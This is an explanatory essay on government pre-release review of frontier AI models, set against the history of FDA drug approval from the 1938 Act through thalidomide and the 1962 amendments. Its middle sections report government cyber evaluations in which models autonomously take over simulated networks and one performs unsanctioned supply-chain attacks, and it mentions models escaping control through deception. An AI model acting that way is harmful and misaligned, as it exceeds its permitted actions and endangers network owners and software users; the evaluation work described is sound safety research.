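# Government review of frontier AI models before release: can it work without agreed safety tests, and does drug approval show how?

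## What pre-release review is, and the problem that appeared in January 2024

Pre-release review is any process in which a government examines an AI model, or its test results, before the developer releases it. The United States made one kind of review compulsory in early 2024. On January 29, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that the government had invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Under the act, developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to report their safety test results to the Department of Commerce.

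Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar." According to AP's *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests*, the companies had committed to categories of tests but did not have to follow a common standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, had not yet written one.

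The schedule in President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) created this gap. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports and NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for the tests, so the reports would come due about six months before the guidelines. The order also described safe AI as requiring "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations." Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024) reported that some people working with NIST doubted it had the money or expertise to meet its July deadline.

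President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the problem came back within eighteen months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That alarmed officials enough to reverse the White House's position, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review based on classified tests. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the framework, but it did not release the document or the testing metrics, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models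 remains hidden*. It may provide the common standard that was missing in January 2024, but the public cannot read it.

### Frontier models, and what a test of one looks like

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model in 2023 but is far behind the frontier today. Most frontier models began as systems for predicting text, and developers now give them tools to write software, browse the web and carry out long tasks.

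Governments single these models out because their general abilities include some that can do damage. Biden's order covered models that could automate attacks on computer systems, escape human control through deception, or help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using those abilities.

In April 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview for such abilities. The institute's engineers had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network and directed it to attack. The model could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text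 that it reads and writes, in each attempt.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. It did not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

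Several parties can take part in a test like this. The developer builds the model and runs its own tests. A regulator, the Commerce Department's role in 2024, receives results and may have some power over what happens next. A standards body writes methods that others can follow. An outside tester, which need not be a government body, examines a model that somebody else built. For example, the Alignment Research Center, a private group, tested GPT-4. Beth Barnes, who led its evaluation team, said in *Crash Testing GPT-4* that her goal was that, before dangerous systems go out into the world, "someone checks whether they're safe." These roles overlap in the United States because NIST writes standards and also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models itself.

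### Disclosure, access and approval

In public debate, "review" can mean any of three powers, and a government may hold one without the others. Legal scholars make similar distinctions. For example, Guha and colleagues assess disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate tools in an article cited in *From Principles to Rules* (2024).

Disclosure means the regulator receives results the developer has produced. The January 2024 rule was a disclosure rule. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said companies would share their safety data "so we can review it," but the Stanford Emerging Technology Review noted that she did not say what the government might do in response. California now has a transparency law for frontier developers, SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the state's choices in implementing it will matter well outside California.

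With access, officials can run their own tests on the model. The US and UK institutes did this with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. According to NIST, they tested the model for a limited period and gave OpenAI their findings before the public could use it. Similarly, Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Better test standards would not stop developers from declining, and might do little about the other two gaps.

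Under an approval scheme, a regulator can refuse to let a developer release a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes a scheme in which a developer would need a license to deploy a new frontier model widely, and would have to show that it complied with specified safety standards to get and keep the license. The paper compares this to the rule that companies may sell a drug only after it has gone through proper testing. Prominent backers of licensing listed in *Certified Safe* (2024) include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the head of the RAND research organization, Jason Matheny, who both spoke in favor of it before the US Senate.

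In his order, Trump explicitly declined to authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance. But ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. The company said the directive did not specify the security concern. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company also said government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts." The government can therefore stop a model without full approval regulation, which ties the power to refuse to tests that every developer must run.

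How much a regulator needs a common standard depends on which power it has. A regulator that only receives disclosures needs one most, because it has to rely on results that others produced using their own methods. An agency with access to the models can write one test and run it on all of them, which gives comparable results whether or not anyone else agrees with the test. An agency that approves models must also decide which results are bad enough to keep a model off the market, and it can't decide that from comparable results alone.

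### Four layers of a test standard

That difficulty is easier to see if we split a test standard into layers. A complete standard specifies what testers measure, how they run the test, how they report it and what result is acceptable. The table compares UK AISI's network test with the American reporting rule of January 2024.

| Layer | UK AISI's The Last Ones, April 2026 | US reporting rule, January 2024 |
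|---|---|---|
| What testers measure | Ability to take over a small company network without human help | Four broad areas, including biological weapons and software exploits |
| How they run the test | 10 attempts, 100 million tokens each, no defenders | Each company's choice |
| How they report it | Average steps and full successes, published beside other models' scores | Results go to the Commerce Department; the order sets no format |
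| What result is acceptable | None stated | None stated |

The Commerce Department thus had a rough version of the top layer, a recipient for the reports, and little else. Even the top layer requires more than a list of topics. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), an early attempt at a shared set of tests, named 13 categories of hazard but had tests for seven of them. Its developers warned against using it yet to judge whether a system was safe.

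How testers run a test can change the result a great deal, and the score alone doesn't show this. On The Last Ones, models kept getting further as the institute let them use more tokens, and the institute expected Mythos Preview to improve with more than the 100 million it allowed. The average of 22 steps therefore depends on the token limit as well as the model. A company that stopped at a tenth of that limit could honestly report a lower score for the same model.

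Safeguards make an even bigger difference. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report tests both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what an attacker could do after getting around them, and tests with safeguards show whether they hold. On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's record at 12 out of 12, and adds that the network had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An official who saw only "12 out of 12" would overestimate what a member of the public could do with the released product. If another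 company had tested its model with safeguards on, the official could not sensibly compare the two scores.

UK AISI has filled in the top three layers for its own test. It has not said how many steps would be too many, and engineers probably can't settle that alone, because the answer depends on how much risk a society will accept in exchange for a useful product. Trump's order does call for a threshold, with the director of the National Security Agency determining when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model." But the government uses that threshold to choose which models to examine, not as a pass mark for deciding what happens to them afterward.

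### What would count as review working

One view is that review without standards is empty. If every company picks its own tests, a regulator cannot rank two models or tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the test was easy, and no result obliges anyone to act. On this view, the reports are worse than useless because they let everyone believe that somebody is in charge. A milder view is that review without standards is less useful than review with them, since officials will miss some dangers and treat similar models differently, but that they will still learn something they can use.

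A few clear cases of useful review would refute the strong claim. The weak claim is hard to deny, but people disagree about how much is lost, which depends on what they want review to do.

The most obvious aim is to find dangers before the public meets them. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. The model made such attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). To compare the models, the institute had to put all three through the same scenarios, but it did not need an international agreement on what those scenarios should be. This counts against the strong claim, at least for testers with access. However,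 the tests ran with the model's protective filters off, so they do not show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

Review might also change release decisions. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that in late June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the Trump administration's request, when the new framework was still unfinished. This shows that officials can alter a release without an agreed standard, but not that they alter the right ones. A changed decision should count as a success only if it was based on evidence about the model. There was some evidence in the Fable 5 case. By Anthropic's account, researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards, and their report prompted the government's concern. However, they found it outside any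 review and after the model's release.

Deterrence is harder to detect. A developer that expects scrutiny may test more carefully or hold a model back, and then there is no incident to cite. Restraint alone does not prove deterrence either, because a company may hold back for reasons that have little to do with a federal review. Anthropic, for example, limited Mythos Preview about two months before Trump signed his order.

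Finally, review can produce knowledge that is useful beyond any single release decision. The AI Security Institute has tracked cyber abilities since 2023. No model could complete its expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. A government can plan its own defenses around a trend like that without blocking a model. The institute could see the trend because it ran its own tests for several years, but such tests become less useful as models improve. It warned in April that simulated networks without defenses would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another.

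## How drug approval works, and how it ran before its own test standards were settled

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed test results and approved it. The FDA now has written rules on what counts as a proper trial of whether a drug works, but they did not take effect until 1970, 32 years after Congress gave the agency the power to keep drugs off the market. Its record of reviewing drugs in those years is some of the best evidence on whether review before release can work without agreed tests.

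### From animal tests to the label

Drug companies test a new compound on animals before they give it to people. Under the U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962*, the FDA can demand reports of these tests and insist that they are "adequate to justify the proposed clinical testing." The company also tells the agency who will run the human study and where. According to *Assessing the Efficacy and Safety of Medical Technologies* (1978), the study may begin without explicit approval if the FDA does not prohibit it within 30 days.

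*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes three phases of human trials. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to healthy people to look for basic toxicity. In Phases II and III, they give it to people who have the disease to test whether it is safe for them and whether it works. The FDA sees the results at roughly the same time as the company, though in less detail. It can veto stages of development as well as the final sale, so it can stop a drug long before anyone applies to market it.

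After the trials, the company sends the FDA a new drug application, which contains full test reports, the drug's ingredients, a description of how the factory makes it, samples if the agency wants them, and the proposed label. By the early 1970s, a typical application ran to about 30 volumes, a stack 10 to 12 feet high, and some ran to 400 volumes, according to a 1973 Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw.

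The 1962 law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on a drug application, or longer if the company agrees. The agency must refuse the application if the safety tests were inadequate, if they fail to show that the drug is safe, or if it has too little information to tell. It must also refuse if the factory's methods can't guarantee the drug's strength and purity, if there is no substantial evidence that the drug works, or if the label is misleading. The FDA can therefore refuse a drug because the company has not provided enough evidence, without having to show that the drug would hurt anyone. A company that disagrees can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court.

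By law, a drug must be shown to be safe and effective under the conditions that its label describes. The FDA might accept a drug at one dose for one disease and reject it at a higher dose or for a different disease. A company therefore can't win approval with a narrow trial and then put broad claims on the packaging. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA can order changes to the label, require more trials or withdraw its approval.

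### Why the tests and the veto strengthen each other

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell call this kind of system approval regulation. They define it as a system in which a regulator makes a company run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Some rules have only one of these two parts. President Biden's 2023 order made AI developers report test results, but no approval depended on them. Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many governments make companies pay a fee or fill in a form before they enter a market, without asking them to run any experiment.

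The FDA's veto and its required tests strengthen each other. The veto gives the testing rules force, because a company that ignored them would have results the agency would not accept and a drug it could not sell. The tests give the agency grounds for using its veto and a reason to check how companies run their trials, because its decision will rely on the results.

Approval regulation also leads companies to run more tests before they apply, because the FDA usually wants stronger evidence than they would want for their own purposes. Most of the system's cost comes from these tests rather than from the agency's review of them. Carpenter adds that whether the extra testing is good depends partly on how useful the results are to everyone else.

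A company's future products give it another reason to cooperate with the FDA. Drug makers earn more from their newest drugs than from older ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company depends on approvals it does not have yet. If reviewers see the company as careless or evasive, its next application may take longer or fail. This gives the agency influence over the company even in years when it has no decisions to make about the company's drugs.

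Carpenter and Ezell derive these incentives largely from mathematical models and do not measure how strongly real companies respond. The models also assume that the regulator can see every experiment a company runs, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a company may have records from its Phase III trials that the regulator does not. If a company could hide its bad results completely, requiring more tests would achieve much less.

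### A veto without a list of tests

The *Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906* gave the FDA no veto over new drugs. The law banned adulterated and mislabeled drugs, but the government could seize them or prosecute the seller only once they were on the market. It often lost these cases. In 1922, for example, a court decided that the maker of a liniment advertised as a cure for tuberculosis had not committed fraud, because he believed it worked.

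In October 1937 a Tennessee company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new and useful drug against infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. It had checked the mixture's taste and color but not its safety, and the law did not require safety tests. FDA's historian, John Swann, says in *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that a basic search of the scientific literature would have turned up serious problems with the solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children, according to FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*. A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years, and the deaths led Congress to pass it.

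The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug and to include full reports of their safety investigations, but it did not specify which investigations to carry out. The FDA could refuse an application that lacked "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable," and Congress left the agency to work out what that meant for each drug. Because the wording was vague, the FDA could start to expect a better test when pharmacologists developed one, without asking Congress for a new law. The Act also let the agency suspend a drug already on sale if tests by new methods showed that it was unsafe.

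Congress was much more exact about purity. For drugs listed in the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference book of drug standards, the Act required the government to use the book's tests of strength and purity. If a test was missing or inadequate and the book's publishers did not fix the problem, the government could write its own. So in 1938 the FDA could use agreed tests to check whether a drug matched its label, but it had no agreed way to determine whether the drug was safe.

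The Act's more dangerous weakness was that an application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day unless the FDA acted, although the agency could extend the period to 180 days. The company had to supply the evidence, but the FDA had to object in time, so an overworked reviewer could clear a drug by doing nothing. By 1962, 9,457 applications had taken effect under this system.

### Thalidomide

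In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a German sedative. Doctors in more than 20 countries were already prescribing it, often to pregnant women with morning sickness. The FDA gave the four-volume application to a chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. The medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had been at the agency for a month. She later guessed that her colleagues had given the application to a newcomer because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*.

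Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, thought the company's evidence was closer to testimonials than to clinical research. She also wanted data on long-term toxicity because of how people would use a sedative, and the application had none. She sent the application back as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. The 1938 Act did not mention long-term toxicity studies, but its phrase "adequate tests" gave her the authority to decide that this drug needed one.

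The statute let the FDA refuse a drug when it had too little information to judge its safety. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* incorrectly states that Kelsey had to prove thalidomide unsafe to turn it down. The difference was crucial in the fall of 1960, when Kelsey knew nothing about the harm the drug was doing in Europe and could not have proved it dangerous.

Merrell complained to Kelsey's superior and threatened to go to the head of the agency, but her colleagues and superiors supported her and the complaints failed. If Carpenter and Ezell are right about incentives, a company that expects to submit more drugs should avoid this kind of fight. Merrell's behavior suggests that the incentive can be weak when a company badly wants one particular approval.

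In early 1961 Kelsey learned of a report in a British medical journal that linked thalidomide to peripheral neuritis, a painful nerve condition of the hands and feet. She asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy, because she had studied how drugs cross the placenta during World War II. Late that year a pediatrician in Germany and a gynecologist in Australia independently traced a wave of severe birth defects, including shortened or missing limbs, to thalidomide. The drug came off the German market immediately. Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962, so the FDA never had to formally refuse it.

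By Swann's count, thalidomide caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide, about 17 of them in the United States. In about seven of the American cases, the parents had brought the drug in from abroad. The other ten or so came from Merrell's trials. The 1938 Act exempted drugs that qualified experts were only investigating, so the FDA could stop the sale of a drug but had little control over who received it before then. The FDA had assumed that a few dozen doctors were taking part in the trials, but Merrell had supplied more than 1,000, who gave thalidomide to as many as 20,000 patients, including more than 600 pregnant women.

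It is hard to know how much credit Kelsey herself deserves for keeping thalidomide off the U.S. market. The law did not list the tests that a sedative needed, so a more trusting medical officer could have accepted the testimonials. Few reviewers would have had her background in pregnancy research. However, others in her bureau shared her worries, and UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* also credits "a handful of FDA colleagues". Her superiors could have overruled her and did not. The law and the agency allowed her to hold thalidomide back, but doing so probably took someone stubborn and unusually well informed. A written requirement for long-term and pregnancy studies would have made the outcome depend less on which reviewer got the file.

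Kelsey first objected to thalidomide without any evidence from abroad, but such evidence later largely decided the outcome. She had asked good questions, and Merrell might eventually have answered them to the FDA's satisfaction. Her objections kept the drug off the American market for about a year. During that year, the discovery of injured children in countries where the drug was already on sale revealed a danger that Merrell's tests had missed, and this ended the matter. If the United States had been the first country to consider the drug, the FDA would have needed a study that could detect the danger, and no standard required Merrell to run one.

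### How the FDA came to define a proper trial

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959. A former drug company executive testified at his hearings that some products did not work, and Kefauver introduced a bill that would give the FDA more control over drug research. The bill made little progress until he and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey and thalidomide to the *Washington Post* in July 1962. President Kennedy signed it into law that October.

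The law's biggest change was to make companies show that a new drug was effective as well as safe. This had little to do with thalidomide, which did seem to work as a sedative. Other clauses dealt more directly with what had gone wrong. The FDA now had to approve a drug explicitly, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency hadn't objected. The agency could also make doctors in a trial sign an agreement to supervise their patients and not pass the drug on, and it had to require those doctors to seek patients' consent, with some exceptions.

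To show that a drug worked, a company needed "substantial evidence," which Congress defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The Senate Judiciary Committee expected experts to disagree about many drugs and did not want disagreement alone to keep a drug off the market. But Congress did not specify what made an investigation well controlled, and the FDA took seven years to do so.

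The agency finally wrote a definition because of a fight over old drugs. The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone, and companies had two years to find evidence that these worked. The FDA was too busy with new applications to check them all, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences and its research arm, and they assigned 180 specialists to 30 panels. The panels used evidence from the manufacturers, the FDA's files and the medical literature, according to the National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study* (2013). They had to work out some of their own criteria as they went. Their final report, the National Research Council's *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969), includes statements on how to judge drugs for nausea and for angina, a type of chest pain.

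When the FDA tried to act on the panels' findings, manufacturers fought back. The agency twice tried to take antibiotics off the market before it had dealt with the makers' objections, and it suffered setbacks both times. In September 1969 it issued rules that described for the first time the evidence it would accept that a drug worked. The antibiotic disputes apparently led to these rules, according to Judge Latchum in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970). The new standards threatened thousands of products already on sale, and the manufacturers sued. In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association v. Finch* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware struck the rules down because the FDA had not let anyone comment on them first. The agency asked for comments, issued similar rules in May 1970, and won when the manufacturers sued again.

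Under the 1970 rules, a study needed a written plan stating its purpose. The researchers had to choose suitable patients, take steps to reduce bias, and explain how they had observed and analyzed the results. They also had to compare the drug with something else, such as a placebo, in one of four recognized ways. A study without such a comparison could support other evidence but could not get a drug approved by itself. The FDA would not consider isolated case reports at all, so testimonials like those that had annoyed Kelsey in 1960 no longer counted as evidence that a drug worked.

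These rules made it easier for the FDA to use its veto. A company about to lose an approval could ask for a hearing, and the agency had thousands of drugs to deal with. Once the FDA had defined a proper study, it could deny a hearing to any company that had no such study. The Supreme Court accepted this procedure in 1973 because the FDA could not do its job if it had to hold a hearing for every doubtful drug. Even with the standard in place, the justices in that case disagreed about whether one company's studies were good enough to earn it a hearing, and a majority decided they were.

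The veto came first and helped produce the standard, because the FDA had to explain its refusals to companies willing to go to court. But the agency could draw on existing science. Medical professors had told Kefauver's subcommittee about control groups, placebos and blinding, in which patients and doctors do not know who is getting the drug. Even the manufacturers seemed to agree that the FDA's criteria were sound for new drugs. They objected mainly to applying those criteria to old drugs, and argued that there were not enough researchers to retest everything. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology, and that its idea of testing drugs in phases drew heavily on the work of cancer researchers. The delay between 1962 and 1970 therefore had more to do with law and administration than with doubt about how to run a trial.

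Even the 1970 rules did not specify how much benefit a drug had to provide, so they lacked the last layer of a complete test standard, an acceptable result.

### What the FDA had let through

The review of older drugs also shows how well the FDA had done without these rules, though the results look very different depending on what one counts. The panels examined about 16,500 claims for about 4,000 drugs, many of which had several claims on their labels. The FDA then made its own decisions, which took much longer. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) quotes the agency's count of the drugs it had found effective by 1984. The number it had found ineffective comes from an encyclopedia entry, *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*, and is less certain.

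| What the reviewers counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that lacked substantial evidence, according to the panels | 70% of about 16,500 | FindLaw |
| Drugs that worked for every claimed use, according to the panels | 434 of about 4,000 (11%) | FindLaw |
| Drugs that the panels rated ineffective, or ineffective as fixed combinations | About 7% | Latchum |
| Drugs that the FDA had found effective for at least one use by 1984 | About 2,225 of 3,400 (65%) | Karst |
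| Drugs that the FDA had found ineffective by 1984 | 1,051 of 3,443 (31%) | *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation* |

The panels rated few drugs as clearly ineffective. Most received intermediate ratings such as "probably effective" or "possibly effective," or were found to work for some of their claimed uses but not others. The panels often had little evidence to judge by. *Disclosure of drug efficacy study evaluations in labeling and advertising*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats their verdict that the evidence of effectiveness was poor. For nearly all of these drugs, the FDA had decided by 1984 whether the drug worked for at least one use, and it found that about a third did not.

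Better test standards would not have prevented most of these failures, because before 1962 the law did not require companies to prove that their drugs worked. The maker of Lutrexin, for example, recommended it for threatened miscarriage and premature labor. The FDA told the company that its studies were not well enough controlled to support its claims, and urged it not to promote the drug for threatened miscarriage. The reviewers could recognize a bad study without a written standard, but the 1938 Act allowed the FDA to consider only safety, so it let the application take effect.

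The FDA's record on safety is harder to judge, because the panels assessed whether drugs worked. Keeping thalidomide off the US market was a success for the 1938 system, but one case can't show how many dangerous drugs the agency caught or missed in those years.

Cleaning up took far longer than the original reviews. The FDA estimated that for every drug it had cleared on safety alone, companies were selling five identical or similar ones, often without having applied for approval. Manufacturers could ask for hearings and appeal, and the agency's policy was to let them keep selling in the meantime. In early 2016, just under 250 product listings still contained ingredients from the unfinished cases, and the FDA had approved only about 50 of those products. The agency was still issuing final decisions in April 2022, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, when a few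 cases remained open 60 years after Congress had ordered the review.

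## Proposals to review AI models like drugs, and the difficulty of saying what is reviewed

The FDA reviews one drug at a time, for the uses on its label. Since 2023 various people have proposed similar reviews for AI models, but they disagree about what should trigger a review, who should run the tests and who should be able to refuse approval. They also have to define what is being reviewed, which is harder for a model than for a drug.

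### The proposals, from 2023 to 2026

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, recommended to Congress in 2023, among other rules, an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI that evaluates large-scale deployment" and balances risks against benefits, as Carpenter and Ezell quote him. Under his proposal, a company could have trained a model and tried it on a few users without permission. Review would have begun when the company wanted to release the model to the public, and Marcus wanted independent scientists to get access before then.

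The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) worked the idea out in more detail. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and drew mainly on the FDA's strictest category of medical devices. It proposed that a regulator first decide whether a developer could sell a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build products on. The developer would have to show that the model was safe, and outside auditors would check. In high-risk fields, the existing regulator would then review products that use the model. The institute expected the cost to favor big companies and suggested lighter requirements for small ones with few users.

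In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, brought together specialists in drugs, law and computing, who thought "an FDA for AI" was a blunt metaphor. The institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* credits the FDA with keeping bad drugs off the market and with forcing companies to find out and record how their drugs work, in an industry that used to be largely opaque. The specialists wanted AI companies to prove that their products help people, because regulators have concentrated on harm. The FDA's review of its older drugs supports this request, since it found that many did not work. The specialists did not agree on everything or design a full scheme, but they thought approval would suit finished applications better than the base models they are built on.

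The idea reached the White House in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order on models that might create security vulnerabilities. Developers would release these models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

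The White House soon backed away. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes resistance from the tech industry and from other parts of the administration. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, promised to empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy." Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, quotes her approvingly in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. On May 21 Trump called off the order's signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of it, as Görgen (2026) recounts in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*.

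When Trump did sign an order on June 2, it declined to authorize a new licensing scheme. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks said the order expressly forbade one, which is an overstatement, because no executive order could stop Congress from creating such a scheme. A month later Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, said "There will not be an FDA for AI," arguing that an agency that made developers hire lawyers before each release would slow progress. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) notes that he said this weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to pull a model.

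Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a permanent regulator. In June he proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explained that he had previously asked only for disclosure laws because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He thought that Mythos Preview had now made the danger of cyberattacks undeniable and that government should be able to block or reverse a release.

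The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay would require developers to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that makes any of these worse. Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator, who would read its unredacted risk reports, get access to its most capable models and publish a review.

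The framework is looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It sets no waiting period before release, and it lists several options for the power to block one. Under one option, an agency could block a release only if the developer had not completed the required reports, the evaluator was unqualified or not independent, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the risk. Even the 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to object and let it use its own judgment.

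OpenAI had published a plan eight days earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that OpenAI's plan was far more detailed on how federal law should override state law than on how to measure a model or where to set the thresholds.

By November Amodei wanted more than Anthropic had asked for in June. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models, and the government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. Amodei wanted a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Michael Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, thinks the plan comes close to a license to train.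 *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) contrasts it with a memo OpenAI's leaders published the same day, which called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes but gave government no role in enforcing them.

| Proposal | What would trigger review | Who would test | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2023 | Large-scale deployment | Independent scientists | An FDA-like regulator |
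| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | Sale of a foundation model, then its use in high-risk fields | Developers and outside auditors | A regulator for the model, existing agencies for its uses |
| AI Now Institute, 2024 | Mainly the sale or use of a finished application | Developers, who would also have to show benefit | A regulator, before the product reaches the market |
| Hassett, May 2026 | Potential to create security vulnerabilities | Not specified | The government, by implication |
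| Anthropic, June 2026 | Training compute and company size | Developers and independent evaluators | An agency or a court, with several options for limiting its power |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | Agencies or testers they license | The government |

Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. He wrote that the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. VandeHei and Allen (2026), who quote him in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reply that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and customize.

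Anthropic's June framework addresses part of this charge. It would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so Anthropic would have to comply and most startups would not. This exemption would spare small companies the cost of review, but it would also leave their models unreviewed. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry of a few giant companies, because officials can keep track of them all, so a regulator may have its own reason to prefer such an industry.

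Legislators have mostly chosen weaker powers. The strictest state bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that resembled existing company practice became law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A Senate package from Mark Warner would require developers of covered frontier models to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days in advance, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

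### Why a model is harder to pin down than a molecule

All these schemes need a product that a regulator can identify. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA regulates the molecule even more than the company that makes it. Because thousands of patients take the same molecule, the agency can pool their experiences. If a drug damages patients' livers at one hospital, doctors elsewhere know which of their own patients to check. When a customer reports an accident with an AI model, other customers may be running a different version with different tools, so the regulator must work out whether the report applies to them.

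The FDA reviews the whole drug product, not just the molecule, because the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide was the solvent. A regulator could define an AI product in a similar way, as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its safeguards, its tools and its terms of use. But customers change this combination all the time.

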